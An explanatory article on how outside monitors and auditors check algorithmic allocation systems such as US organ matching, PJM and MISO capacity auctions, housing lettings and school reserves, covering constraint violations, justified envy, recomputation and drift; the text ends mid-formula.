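# Independent monitoring and auditing of algorithmic allocation systems

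## How allocation systems work and who checks them

Governments and companies use algorithms to allocate many scarce goods, such as donor organs, school places, public housing, electricity grid capacity and advertising slots. An allocation system consists of the rules, software and staff that determine who receives a good, and the operator is the organisation that runs the system. In independent monitoring and auditing, people outside the operator check whether the good is allocated according to the rules.

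The stakes can be high. About 100,000 people are on the United States transplant list at any time, and surgeons performed just over 49,000 transplants in 2025, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works and what to ask* (2026). Checking allocations is difficult because staff may have permission to depart from a ranking, and a ranking they follow exactly may rest on false inputs or on a rule that somebody manipulated beforehand.

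### The match run and the capacity auction

In the United States, software ranks the candidates for each organ from a deceased donor. The national Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which Congress provided for in 1984, keeps the waiting list and writes the allocation policies. A federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees the network. Organ procurement organisations recover the organs; the Congressional Research Service's *Organ Procurement and Transplantation* (2025) counted 55 of these non-profits, each with its own territory. When one of them has a donor, its staff enter the organ's details, and the software filters out unsuitable candidates and ranks the rest in a list called the match run. The procurement organisation offers the organ to the first candidate's hospital, and if the transplant team there declines it, the offer moves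 to the next candidate. HHS (2025), the health department that includes HRSA, uses the term "allocation out of sequence" for an offer, acceptance or transplant that departs from this order, a practice that has become more common.

PJM Interconnection, which runs the electricity grid in all or part of thirteen eastern and midwestern states, holds auctions for capacity, meaning a power plant's commitment to be available in a given future year. PJM forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve margin and draws a curve of how much it will buy at each price. Plant owners offer megawatts at prices they choose, and software accepts the cheapest set of offers that the power lines between zones allow, until supply meets the curve. All winners in a zone receive the same price, which electricity customers pay. An owner with enough plants could push that price up by asking for more, which is one reason such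 markets have a monitor, a body that watches for rule-breaking, the use of market power and faults in the rules themselves. PJM's monitor is a separate company, Monitoring Analytics. Its *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) describes a remit that includes PJM's own conduct, which has led to open disagreement between the company and PJM.

### The parts of an allocation system

Allocation starts with deciding who is eligible, and this step can matter more than any later one. American transplant hospitals have wide discretion over whom they put on the waiting list, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and the network does not prescribe criteria. A kidney specialist told ABC News that a patient turned away by one hospital may get a successful transplant at another. Auditors who check only the match run will miss patients who were left out of it.

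Next, the system scores or ranks those who are eligible, then applies the limits, quotas or priorities that the allocation must respect regardless of its other aims. A matching step then produces the assignments. Organ allocation systems make offers to one candidate at a time, while PJM's software settles all the offers in the auction together.

The last part is human override, which includes skipping a name on the list and declining an organ. The same specialist cited a study of kidney transplants that found roughly a 16-fold difference between centres in how quickly patients received one, partly because some surgeons accept kidneys that others refuse. People also make judgements before the ranking exists. Liver candidates have a calculated severity score, and a hospital can ask a review board for a higher one. Under the network's policy manual, OPTN (2024), the candidate receives the requested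 score if the board fails to decide within 21 days. The manual labels that outcome "assigned" rather than "approved", which lets an auditor count how many exceptions nobody decided on.

### Points formulas, optimisers and learned scores

A fixed points formula is the easiest kind of ranking to check. Each lung candidate in the United States has a composite allocation score between 0 and 100, the sum of separate scores for separate goals. The candidate with the most points for an organ has the highest priority for it, according to HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. The score changes from one offer to the next because it depends partly on the distance between the donor's hospital and the candidate's. An outsider who has the inputs and the weights that applied on the day can redo the sum by hand. HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect*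 reports that a revision of the formula gave every lung candidate on the list a new score and proportionately cut the points for exceptions that a review board had already approved.

An optimiser compares whole sets of assignments and picks the set with the best total. Kidney paired donation works this way. Someone who wants to give a kidney to a relative but is biologically incompatible can swap with another pair in the same position, and the network's software generates possible two-way and three-way swaps and longer chains. Suppose pair A could swap with B or C, and B could also swap with D. The swap between A and B may be the best medical match, but it yields two transplants and leaves C and D unmatched. Matching A with C and B with D yields four, so a program that maximises the number of transplants will choose those swaps. Verifying the result for pair A requires data on the entire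 pool, not just pair A's file, and a result in PJM's auction likewise can't be checked in isolation.

Learned scores come from a statistical model that developers fit to past records. Moon and Guha (2026) report in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* that homelessness services in North America increasingly use such models to decide who gets housing support first, for instance by predicting a person's risk of becoming chronically homeless. An auditor with the model and the inputs can confirm that the office ran the model correctly, but this establishes less than it would for the lung score. Because no official chose the individual weights, a match between the computed and recorded scores doesn't show whether the score tracks need at all. Checking that requires data on what later happened to people.

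### Objectives and constraints

An objective is the quantity that a system maximises or minimises. A high value on one part of the objective can make up for a low value on another, but it cannot make up for breaching a constraint. Distance in the lung score is part of the objective, so a very urgent patient far away can outrank a less urgent one nearby. Medical compatibility is a constraint, so an incompatible candidate is excluded regardless of their points.

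Some constraints override a ranking. When a donor's lung and kidney are both available, OPTN policy requires the procurement organisation to offer the kidney with the lung to certain lung candidates before offering it to people who need only a kidney. An adult qualifies with a lung score of at least 25 and documented kidney disease. Someone who looked only at the kidney ranking would see the top patient passed over for someone much lower on the list, but this would not be a violation.

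Rules' names do not reliably show whether they are constraints or targets. In PJM's auction for 2027/2028, the "reliability requirement" was a target that could be missed. Monitoring Analytics reports that the auction ended 6,516.6 megawatts short of the capacity it needed. The strict constraint was a maximum price, which PJM had agreed with the governor of Pennsylvania after he complained about the cost of earlier rules. The monitor calculates that the auction would have cost about $26.3 billion instead of $16.4 billion under the demand curve that PJM had proposed without that agreement.

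Priority orders and quotas also behave differently when the number of applicants changes, which matters to anyone who reads allocation statistics from outside. Moon and Guha formalise both. Take $B$ units of a good and groups of people, where group $i$ has $n_i$ members. Under what they call hierarchical prioritisation, the groups receive the good in order of rank until it runs out. Everyone above the cutoff group is served, everyone below it gets nothing, and each member of the cutoff group has the chance

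$$P_i = \frac{B - \sum_{j<i} n_j}{n_i}$$

on the simplifying assumption that all its members are equally likely to receive what is left. Under weighted prioritisation each group has a weight $w_i$ and receives a fixed share, so that a member's chance is

$$P_i = \min\left(1, \frac{w_i B}{n_i \sum_j w_j}\right)$$

With 100 flats and groups of 60, 80 and 200 applicants, the hierarchical rule houses the whole first group, half of the second and none of the third. If eight more people join the first group, the second group's chance falls from 50 to 40 percent, even though nobody has changed or broken a rule. With weights of 50, 30 and 20, the groups' chances start at about 83, 38 and 10 percent. The same eight applicants then lower the first group's chance to about 74 percent and don't affect the other groups. A fall in one group's success rate is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing until the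 observer knows how the rule works and who else applied.

### A housing office

Real systems mix these designs, as does this invented example of a housing office that lets 100 flats a month. Each flat goes to the highest-ranked eligible applicant who accepts it. At least 10 in every 100 flats go to wheelchair users, and this reserve overrides rank. Staff may otherwise bypass rank only for emergencies on a published list. The office expects these emergencies to account for 2 percent of lettings.

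If offers in strict order of rank would house seven wheelchair users in one month, and the office must find three more further down the list to fill the reserve, three higher-ranked applicants wait longer. With two emergencies and an unknown number of refusals as well, many flats may properly go to people who were not at the top. To tell these lettings from improper ones, an outsider needs the ranking as it stood on the day, a record of every offer and refusal, proof of who qualified for the reserve, and the grounds for each emergency. Refusals are the easiest to abuse, because if a clerk can enter ones that never took place, a flat can pass down the list to anyone the clerk likes and the paperwork will look correct.

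The reserve is a constraint, so nine wheelchair users in 100 lettings breaks it. The 2 percent emergency figure is only an expectation, so a month with four genuine emergencies is allowed. But even one letting for an "emergency" that is not on the list breaks the rules.

### Monitors, audits and enforcement

Several kinds of check apply to systems like these, and the same organisation may carry out more than one. The checks differ in when they happen, what evidence they use and, above all, what the checker can do about a problem.

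| Check | Who acts | When | Evidence | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before launch | The operator or an outside tester | Before the rules take effect | Past or invented cases | To advise delay or changes |
| Monitoring | A body or program separate from the operator | Continuously or at short intervals | Records of decisions as they arrive | To ask questions, publish and refer |
| Audit | An examiner with stated criteria | Over a bounded period | Sampled files, interviews, site visits | To report findings |
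| Appeal | A person whom a decision affects | After the decision | That person's own case | To have the decision reviewed |
| Enforcement | A regulator or court | After a finding or referral | The case file | To order changes, fine or exclude |

Testing before launch can show that a formula will give some group far too little of the good being allocated, but not what staff will do once the system is allocating real flats or organs.

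A monitor sees the decisions themselves but usually has no power over them. In each capacity auction, Monitoring Analytics evaluates every offer cap, which is the most that a seller with market power may ask. PJM separately reviews offers for compliance with its rules and may reject them. The monitor may not reject offers and has "no prosecutorial or enforcement authority". If it suspects a violation, it discusses the matter with the company involved and analyses the market data. If it finds enough credible evidence, it sends a formal referral to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), then investigates further only at the direction of FERC's staff. For organs, HHS launched a public dashboard in August 2025 that shows possible out-of-sequence allocations by organisation and period. An entry there is grounds for investigation and not yet a finding.

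Audits are more thorough but less frequent. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that pays for much transplant care, examines each procurement organisation at least once every four years through site visits, interviews and records, according to the Congressional Research Service. OPTN (2019) lists the network's own procedures, which include allocation reviews, desk reviews, on-site surveys and special reviews at HRSA's direction. A committee of the network judges fellow members in confidence, which is meant to encourage candour but prevents outsiders from seeing how it reached a conclusion.

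Appeals also miss decisions that applicants never learn about. An applicant at rank 40 can't appeal if they never find out that a flat went to someone at rank 300. It is easier to complain about a rule than about a single hidden decision. For example, any interested person can send the Secretary of Health and Human Services critical comments on a network policy, and the Secretary can order the network to revise it.

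Enforcement is the only check in the table that can compel anybody. Under the federal regulation (eCFR, *Reviews, evaluation, and enforcement*), the network's board reports suspected noncompliance to the Secretary and recommends action, which may go as far as ending a hospital's participation in Medicare. The Secretary may accept the recommendation, decline it, ask for more information or take other action. Mukherjee (2026), in *HHS moves to decertify organ procurement group over patient safety failures*, reported that the department had moved to decertify Network for Hope, whose removal could disrupt donation in Kentucky, Indiana, Ohio and West Virginia. Under a CMS rule of November 2026, an organisation can lose its certification over one unsafe practice if that practice poses an imminent threat, according to Crowell & Moring's summary, *CMS Finalizes Its 2026 Organ Procurement Organization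 Rule* (2026).

Regulators, though, may be able to enforce less than monitors can observe. In February 2025 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the network's current policies lacked the Secretary's approval and were therefore voluntary from HRSA's perspective, although the network could still revoke a member's membership for ignoring them. CMS ranks procurement organisations for recertification by their donation and transplantation rates. Neither rate measures whether the organs went to patients in the order of the match run, so an organisation could do well on both while its staff skipped people on the list.

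## Constraint violations: defining them and finding them

Passing someone over and breaking a rule are separate acts, and staff can do either without the other. How much of the record a monitor needs to see depends on whether the constraint applies to one decision at a time, compares two people, or covers a total.

### Eligibility, priority and totals

Constraints on single decisions mostly concern eligibility. Suppose the housing office in the earlier example also has an income limit. Letting a flat to someone who earns more than the limit is a violation no matter who else was waiting, so the monitor needs only the rule and the recipient's file to detect it.

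The file may be false, though. In April 2026 FERC ordered six affiliated companies, collectively American Efficient, to return nearly $410 million plus interest and pay a $722 million penalty, according to National Law Review's *FERC Imposes $1.1 Billion Penalty for Alleged 'Brazen' Capacity Market Fraud* (2026). Capacity markets had allowed companies to sell reductions in electricity demand, from products such as efficient light bulbs and insulation, alongside the output of power plants. FERC concluded that American Efficient neither owned nor legally controlled the reductions it sold, which violated two grid operators' tariffs (the prices and rules that an operator files with FERC and has to follow). The auction records showed what the companies had offered but not whether they controlled it. The companies began selling in 2014, and the order came nearly five years after FERC opened its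 investigation. PJM's monitor filed complaints against a group of energy efficiency sellers in May 2024 and May 2025, and FERC's *Pending Complaints* still listed both in November 2026.

Checking a priority constraint requires comparing people. To check whether a flat went to the right applicant, the monitor needs the ranking from the day the flat was allocated, along with the eligibility and answers of everyone ranked above the recipient.

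A quota or other constraint on totals can be broken even when each decision is proper by itself. If wheelchair users received nine of the office's 100 flats when the minimum was ten, the monitor cannot single out one letting as wrong. The monitor needs a record of every letting in the period, and the rule has to specify the period. An office that lets eight flats to wheelchair users in one month and 12 in the next meets a quota of 20 over two months but breaks a quota of ten a month.

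A decision can pass one of these checks and fail another. Allocating a flat to an eligible wheelchair user at rank 300 counts towards the reserve, but it is a violation if an eligible wheelchair user at rank 150 wanted the flat and no exception applied. An operator that reports only its quota figures would look compliant even if its staff chose favourites within the reserved group.

### Justified envy

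The priority check has a precise form. Let $g$ be a particular flat, organ or school place. Person $i$ has a complaint about person $j$ if all of the following are true:

- $i$ ranks above $j$ for $g$ under the rules in force that day.
- $i$ was eligible for $g$.
- $i$ would have accepted $g$ in place of whatever $i$ received, if anything.
- $j$ received $g$.
- The record contains no exception for the decision.

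Economists call this justified envy. Person $i$ envies $j$ because $i$ would rather have what $j$ got, and the envy is justified because $i$ had the better claim. Someone at rank 50 may envy the person at rank 10, but that envy is not justified, because the person at rank 10 had the better claim.

Whether $i$ would have accepted is usually the hardest condition to establish. Families applying for school places often rank schools beforehand, so a monitor can look up whether a child would have preferred another school to the one assigned. A housing office that makes one offer at a time has no such list, so if staff never offered the flat to $i$, nobody knows whether $i$ would have taken it. Past refusals are a poor guide, because someone who refused three upstairs flats might have taken one on the ground floor. A monitor can reasonably presume that people would have accepted unless they had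 already ruled out that type of flat in writing. This will produce some false alarms, but without this presumption staff could defend skipping anyone by claiming afterwards that the person wouldn't have been interested.

The last condition is easy to check but also easy to misuse, because it removes from the list every decision with an exception on file, whether or not the exception was valid. If a clerk can clear an entry by typing "emergency", the number of justified complaints will fall as the number of false emergencies rises. So the monitor also needs to review the recorded exceptions and publish the two numbers together.

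Counting violations also needs some care, because one wrong decision can produce many of them. Suppose a flat goes to the applicant at rank 300 while 40 eligible people above that applicant would have taken it. The test finds 40 pairs of people with justified envy, but staff made only one wrong decision, and only the highest-ranked of the 40 lost a flat because of it. A monitor that reported 40 violations would overstate the problem and make this office look worse than one that had wrongly skipped one person on each of 20 occasions.

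Reserves complicate the comparison further. When a flat goes to a wheelchair user under the reserve, higher-ranked applicants who don't use a wheelchair have no valid complaint, so the monitor compares the recipient only with other wheelchair users. For unreserved flats, it compares the recipient with all applicants. The monitor therefore needs the office to record whether it let each flat from the reserve or from the general supply. If staff can add that label after the letting, they can use it to excuse almost any letting to a wheelchair user.

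### Counts and chances

A monitor with records of all 100 lettings can check a quota on realised numbers by counting, without using statistics.

Rules about chances are different. Suppose instead that the office lets its flats by lottery, that every applicant must have the same chance, and that one applicant in ten uses a wheelchair. Wheelchair users should receive about ten flats in 100, but luck will move the figure from month to month. If the pool of applicants is large, the probability that they receive $k$ or fewer of $n$ flats is

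$$P(X \le k) = \sum_{m=0}^{k} \binom{n}{m} p^m (1-p)^{n-m}$$

where $p$ is their share of the applicants. With $n = 100$ and $p = 0.1$, a fair lottery gives them nine flats or fewer in about 45 percent of months, and five or fewer in about 6 percent. Nine flats would break the quota but are no evidence at all against the lottery. Five are grounds for a closer look. If wheelchair users received only 5 percent of the flats over a whole year, or 60 out of 1,200, luck would stop being a plausible explanation, since the probability of that is below one in ten million.

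Monitors who run many such tests will also find problems that don't exist. One that tests 20 groups each month, and investigates whenever a result had less than a 5 percent probability, should expect up to about one false alarm a month from a perfectly fair lottery. (Tests for slow change over many months raise further difficulties, which the section on drift covers.)

An examiner who sees only a sample of decisions has to estimate even a simple count. If 5 percent of an office's lettings were improper, an auditor who drew 50 files at random would find nothing wrong about 8 percent of the time. The problem is worse for quotas, because a sample can't establish whether the total was nine or ten. This is a good reason to give monitors the complete record of decisions, even if auditors open only some of the files behind it.

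### Meta's housing advertisements

The parties to a dispute about chances can argue indefinitely over whether a gap is due to luck, so they may prefer to agree on a number in advance. Meta did something like this in 2022, when it settled a US Justice Department case over housing advertisements. Advertising slots are scarce, and Meta's software decides which people in an advertiser's target audience see a given advertisement.

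*Algorithm Audits* (2025), a slide presentation on the California State Assembly's website, uses the settlement as a case study. The harm was the unequal display of housing advertisements by race and gender. The settlement measures it by comparing the eligible audience (people who could have seen the advertisement) with the actual audience (those who did). Meta must keep the difference within targets that cover several areas and tighten over time, and an independent monitor checks whether it does. The slides link to verification reports from June and October 2023.

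The difference between the audiences is an "earth mover distance", which is the smallest share of one distribution that one would have to move to turn it into the other. If moving people between any two groups counts the same, the distance is

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

where $p_k$ is group $k$'s share of the eligible audience and $q_k$ its share of the actual one. Take an invented advertisement whose eligible audience is 60 percent group A, 25 percent group B and 15 percent group C, while the people who saw it were 70, 20 and 10 percent. The distance is half of 10 + 5 + 5, or 10 percentage points.

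If that figure has a limit, a monitor can check compliance by arithmetic, without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. The same presentation has a flow chart for fairness audits, in which the auditor asks whether the differences between groups are "big" and, if so, whether a valid factor explains them. The chart leaves the definition of "big" to a separate process. A numerical target defines it before anyone knows the results.

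Chance still affects the distance, however. If the software shows an advertisement to 20 people picked at random from an audience that is half women and half men, the distance will average about nine percentage points. With 2,000 viewers, it will average less than one. A strict limit on every advertisement would therefore penalise small campaigns for chance variation. The target works better with a minimum audience size, or as a requirement that most advertisements fall within the limit.

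Using the eligible audience as the baseline is also a weakness. If an advertiser's own choices exclude most of one group, Meta's software can deliver the advertisement to a perfect cross-section of the people who remain, and the distance will be zero. The metric does not measure exclusion at the eligibility stage, which is like a transplant hospital never putting a patient on the waiting list. A monitor would have to compare the eligible audience with the wider population to find the people left out.

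### When a reserve has no effect

A quota can also fail to achieve its purpose even when the operator meets it in full. Boston's public schools reserved seats for children in a school's walk zone, the area within walking distance, but the order in which the software filled the seats kept the quota from working as intended.

For example, a school might have four seats, two of them reserved for locals. Three local children (L1, L2 and L3) and three non-local children (N1, N2 and N3) apply, and their ranking is L1, N1, L2, N2, L3, N3. Without the reserve, the school would admit the top four, two of whom are local.

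| Procedure | Reserved seats | Open seats | Locals admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | None | L1, N1, L2, N2 | 2 |
| Reserved seats first | L1, L2 | N1, N2 | 2 |
| Open seats first | L2, L3 | L1, N1 | 3 |

If the software fills the reserved seats first, they go to L1 and L2. The two open seats then go to the highest-ranked children left, N1 and N2. The school has admitted the same four children as it would have without a reserve. If the software fills the open seats first, L1 and N1 take them on rank, and the reserved seats go to L2 and L3. L3 then has a place that would have gone to N2 without the reserve.

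The same thing happens at any size, as long as enough locals apply. Call the total number of seats $q$, the number reserved $r$, and let $T(m)$ be the number of locals among the top $m$ applicants. Filling reserved seats first admits

$$\max\left(r,\; T(q)\right)$$

locals, so the reserve matters only if fewer than $r$ locals would have got in on rank. Filling open seats first admits

$$T(q - r) + r$$

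locals, because those who get in on rank no longer use up reserved seats. Reserving seats therefore amounts to a guaranteed minimum under one order, and under the other to a block of seats on top of what locals win for themselves.

Neither order is wrong in itself, and a city might have good reasons to want only a minimum. The problem arises when the public believes it has one arrangement and the software implements the other. A quota check won't detect this, since at least two locals got in under both orders. A test for justified envy won't detect it either, because with reserved seats first nobody got a place ahead of a higher-priority applicant, and with open seats first the reserve justifies giving L3 a place over N2. The monitor has to run the allocation three times, once under each order and once without the reserve, and publish the differences.

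The housing office's rule of "at least 10 in every 100" clearly sets a minimum. A promise to "set aside ten flats" for wheelchair users would have been ambiguous, because the ten could either include wheelchair users who ranked high enough to get a flat anyway or be added to them. If six wheelchair users were among the top 90 applicants and seven among the top 100, the office could have housed either ten or 16 wheelchair users and claimed to have kept its promise.

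### Recomputation, step by step

All of these checks are easier if the monitor can work out for itself what the allocation should have been. This is called recomputation, and it starts from the written rules. The monitor collects the version that applied on each day, along with any amendments and their effective dates, then freezes the collection so that nobody can revise it after the results are known. Dates matter because the right answer may change overnight, as it did when the revised lung formula gave every candidate a new score. If a passage can be read in two ways, the monitor writes down both readings and runs both, as with the two orders of filling reserved seats.

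Next, the monitor must gather the inputs as they stood when staff made each decision. A database that holds only current values is of little use, because an applicant whose income rose in June will look ineligible for a flat she properly received in March. The monitor should also trace a sample of inputs to their sources, such as payslips, hospital records or contracts. Recomputing the results from American Efficient's own claims would have confirmed its sales. Similarly, if a clerk invented an applicant's refusal, the recomputed result would match the recorded one unless somebody phoned the applicant to check.

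The monitor then runs the rules on the inputs and compares the results with what happened. It can do this in two ways, which can give very different numbers of discrepancies. Suppose applicants A, B, C and D are waiting in that order for three identical flats. Staff give the first flat to C, the second to A and the third to B. If the monitor recomputes the whole sequence from the start, the flats should have gone to A, B and C, so all three lettings differ. If it uses the list as it stood before each letting, only the first letting differs, since A was at the top for the second flat and B for the third. The step-by-step comparison is better for finding wrong decisions, while recomputing the full sequence shows who ended up worse off. Here A and B each got a flat later than they should have, and D was unaffected.

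Finally, the monitor classifies the residuals, the cases that don't match. A residual isn't necessarily a violation, and a monitor who reports every residual as one will soon lose the operator's cooperation. Suppose the housing office's monitor recomputes the 100 lettings from one month and finds nine residuals.

| Residuals | What the monitor finds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Documented emergencies on the published list | Valid exceptions |
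| 1 | An "emergency" that is not on the list | Violation |
| 2 | Staff corrected an applicant's data after the letting | Recompute with the data of that day |
| 1 | The monitor's program misread the rule | Fix the program and rerun the month |
| 2 | No explanation on file | Ask the office, and refer if it has no answer |

Between one and three of the nine are violations. The monitor's own mistake belongs in the published table because readers cannot otherwise judge how reliable the rest of the table is. Residuals that recur for the same kind of applicant may also indicate an old exception that nobody has withdrawn, which a later section covers.

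Rerunning the operator's program can't find errors in its code, though it is much less work than writing a new program. Let $R(x)$ be the allocation that the written rules require for inputs $x$, and let $C(x)$ be the one that the operator's code produces. If staff ran the code and followed its output, the actual allocation is $C(x)$. Running the same code on the same inputs gives $C(x)$ again, so the comparison shows no residuals even if $C(x)$ and $R(x)$ differ in every case. A rerun is still worth doing because it can show that staff overrode the output or that somebody altered the records later. To find errors in the code, somebody has to write a second program from the text of the rules, although separately written programs can also fail together, as the section on independence explains.

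### MISO's software error

Errors of this kind can last for years. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) manages the grid in 15 central US states and, like PJM, buys capacity by auction. In August 2025 it disclosed that since 2017 its software had miscalculated how much capacity it needed.

MISO bases this amount on the loss of load expectation, a forecast of how often supply will fall short of demand. Grid planners aim for a shortfall on no more than one day in ten years. ReliabilityFirst, which assesses grid reliability in the PJM and MISO areas, describes the target reserve margin as the megawatts needed to meet that standard. MISO's tariff required the calculation to use the peak hour of each day. The software used all hours instead, according to *MISO to Adjust Settlement Statements for the 2025/26 Planning Resource Auction* (2025), a client note from the law firm Husch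 Blackwell.

Suppose a ten-year simulation has two difficult days. On one, demand exceeds supply at 5 p.m., the peak hour. On the other, supply just covers the peak but falls short at 8 p.m., after solar output has faded. The peak-hour method counts one day of shortage, so the system meets the standard. The all-hours method counts two, so the operator has to buy more capacity. Because the all-hours method includes the peak hour, it can count more days than the peak-hour method but never fewer. This fits MISO's account, reported in RTO Insider's *MISO Discloses $280M Error, Over-procurement in 2025/26 Capacity Auction* (2025), that the error caused it to clear more capacity than intended.

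Buying more capacity raised the price. In the auction for the year starting June 2025, both of MISO's regions cleared at $666.50 per megawatt-day for the summer. According to a complaint by power producers, reported by Utility Dive (2025), the effective price with corrected figures was $459.10 in the North and $292.20 in the South. MISO put the total effect for that year at about $280 million, around 80 percent of it from the summer.

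That sum covers only net positions. A utility that owns as much capacity as its customers need is paid the auction price for its plants and pays the same price for its demand, so the effect of an inflated price largely cancels out. Most utilities in the region either supply their own capacity or buy it before the auction. MISO estimated that the adjustment affected about 10 percent of market participants, but those producers and buyers had gained or lost a great deal.

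### Why the market monitor missed it

MISO has an independent market monitor, a company called Potomac Economics. On 10 July 2025, about six weeks before MISO disclosed the error, Milton (2025), in *IMM Quarterly Report*, told a MISO committee on the monitor's behalf that the markets had performed competitively that spring and that mitigation had been infrequent. (Mitigation means capping the offers of sellers who have market power.)

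The capacity auction had a large error of a kind that checks on bidders' conduct don't look for. Those checks look for bidders who withhold plants or ask too high a price, but the error was in the operator's estimate of how much capacity to buy, which it had settled before anyone bid. If that estimate is too high, honest bidders will produce a price that is too high, and their offers will look normal.

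Checks on prices were not much more likely to find the error. The summer price had risen from $30 to $666.50 in a year, which should have been enough to prompt a closer look. But Wood Mackenzie's *MISO 2025 PRA. Higher prices and fluctuating accreditation* attributes the rise to changes in supply and to a new demand curve that MISO introduced in the same auction. With two good explanations available, few people would have looked for another. Past prices were not a clean baseline either, because the error had been present in every auction since the one for 2018–2019.

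Monitoring bidders sometimes exposes faults in an operator's model, if traders notice them first. Potomac Economics' *IMM Quarterly Report Winter 2025* (2025) describes a mismatch between the models that MISO used for different markets. Trading at the affected location rose eighteen-fold in the days after the mismatch appeared, and the trades earned a profit of over $3 million. A burst of trading like that is easy to spot, but the reserve calculation gave traders no similar chance to make a sudden profit and produced no such burst.

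The monitor also had the skill to check a model. In September 2025 it identified a fault in MISO's limits on power flows, which MISO found had affected the market for eight days. On 9 October the fault led MISO to cut 6 gigawatts of wind power in one hour. Potomac Economics' *IMM Quarterly Report Fall 2025* (2026) records that MISO then repriced the market, and that the monitor used its own market simulation in working with MISO. The fault in the reserve requirement had lasted about eight years under the same monitor. The most likely reason for the difference is that the monitor simulated power flows and market prices, while nobody outside MISO routinely calculated the reserve requirement from the tariff's text. A program to do so would have needed to apply the peak-hour rule, and the first comparison of its result with MISO's figure could have revealed the discrepancy.

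RTO Insider's *MISO IMM* reported that, after the disclosure, the monitor called the error unfortunate but insisted that the resulting prices were efficient. An engineer could defend a method that counts a shortage at eight in the evening, because the shortage is real. But prices can be efficient even when the operator has violated its tariff, so a monitor that checks only efficiency can approve an outcome that breaks the rules.

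### Correcting an error after the money has moved

MISO treated the fault as a "continuing error", for which its tariff provides an "appropriate adjustment". It charged participants that had held more capacity than they needed at the time of the auction and credited those that had been short. Husch Blackwell notes that, on MISO's reading, corrections can go back no more than one year from the date of notification. Most of the period since 2017 therefore could not be corrected. Under such a rule, late detection leaves more of the harm uncorrected.

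Some producers who had to pay complained to FERC. Pelican Power, which represents about 3,415 megawatts of capacity in Louisiana and Texas, filed a complaint in November 2025, and a group of independent producers followed. They argued that MISO was in effect resettling a finished auction, in breach of the filed-rate doctrine, which obliges a regulated company to charge only the rates it has filed with FERC and to change them only for the future. MISO replied that the same doctrine required the adjustment, "however harsh", because the filed tariff called for the peak-hour method and the correction of continuing errors. It also denied that it was rerunning the auction, since it took no new bids and set no new clearing price.

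Potomac Economics sided with the producers and asked FERC to reverse the adjustment because of its effect on incentives. Companies had signed contracts and made investments in good faith on the information available before the auction, and the adjustment made some of those choices look like mistakes. For example, a utility that had bought capacity early to avoid a high auction price might have done better to wait. The Illinois attorney general's office and a coalition of large customers opposed Pelican's complaint. Their position also has some force, because buyers who overpaid had relied on MISO to follow its tariff. By November 2026 neither complaint was on FERC's list of pending cases, but that list doesn't show how closed cases ended.

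PJM had a related dispute, in which it noticed the problem before the auction was final. In its 2022 auction for 2024/25, PJM assumed that certain large power plants and solar facilities would bid in a zone covering parts of Delaware, Maryland and Virginia. Because it regarded them as relatively unreliable, it added a lot of backup to the zone's requirement. The plants and solar facilities then didn't bid, so the backup was unnecessary, but the requirement stayed the same. Judge Henderson (2026), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, put the potential cost to consumers at hundreds of millions of dollars.

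Recomputation would have found no error here, because PJM's software had done what the tariff prescribed. The tariff relied on an assumption that turned out to be false, so PJM had to ask FERC to amend it before lowering the figure. FERC agreed in February 2023. Capacity suppliers who stood to gain from the higher price challenged the decision, and in 2024 another appeals court struck it down, holding that the filed-rate doctrine applies "regardless of where the equities lie". PJM reran the auction and customers faced unusually high prices, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Finds FERC Erred In Declining To Consider Section 206 Relief* (2026).

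In January 2026 Henderson's court ruled that FERC was wrong to think the earlier judgment prevented it from helping those customers. A separate section of the law, which lets FERC act against unjust and unreasonable rates, is an exception to the doctrine. The case went back to FERC in March 2026 so that it could decide whether the rerun auction's results were unjust and unreasonable and what relief, if any, customers should receive for an auction that PJM had begun in 2022.

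## Drift: how an allocation changes without a decision to change it

Drift is a lasting change in who receives a good, without a decision by anyone entitled to set the rules. It need not involve any error. MISO's software made the same error in every auction, so a single comparison with the tariff could have exposed it. But if housing staff correctly apply the rules to applicants who differ from last year's, recomputing the allocations will reveal no discrepancies, even though the flats are going to different kinds of people.

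### Five sources of drift

An allocation may change because the applicants change. Suppose a housing office gives points for overcrowding, and rents in the town rise. Working families move in with relatives, gain those points and overtake single pensioners, who used to get a third of the flats. The families do live in crowded homes, so this may be a good outcome. But the council that wrote the formula never considered whether pensioners should get fewer flats.

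A score can also stop reflecting need. A model that predicts chronic homelessness from nights spent in shelters will underrate people who sleep in their cars because the shelters are full. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, used hospital records to test for similar drift in a calculator that predicts nausea after surgery. The test raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic for a version that nobody had updated, while the predictions of a version that the researchers kept retraining still matched patients' outcomes.

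Retraining a model and switching suppliers carry their own risk because both change the code. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, describes a hypothetical lender whose model passes a fairness audit at launch. Six months later the lender retrains it. Overall accuracy holds steady, so the business dashboard shows nothing unusual, but the gap between groups has widened past the level that would have blocked the launch. Data feeds can also change without approval. If the tax office starts sending monthly incomes to housing software that expects annual ones, almost everyone will pass the income limit.

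One cheap way to detect drift is to run a fixed set of old cases through the software every month. If the results differ, somebody has changed the code or its settings. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) uses a related design, in which an auditor queries a classifier with cases from a fixed pool, one at a time, and tries to reach a reliable verdict with as few queries as possible. Fixed cases cannot reveal changes in the applicants or the live data, so the monitor has to check those separately.

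Staff may start to use their discretion differently. Feng's team cites a hospital warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors were more or less likely to respond to its alerts depending on their earlier experience with it, so the same alert could lead to different treatment a year later. In the housing office, one clerk may begin to interpret "emergency" generously and colleagues may copy the habit. American organ procurement staff have similarly come to depart from the match run more often.

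Finally, supply may shrink while the rules, software and staff stay the same. This usually reduces some people's chances by a larger proportion than others'.

### Scarcity and relative access

Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, explain why with a simple model. Each person has a true level of risk $Z$, and the system ranks people by a score

$$Y = \rho Z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\varepsilon$$

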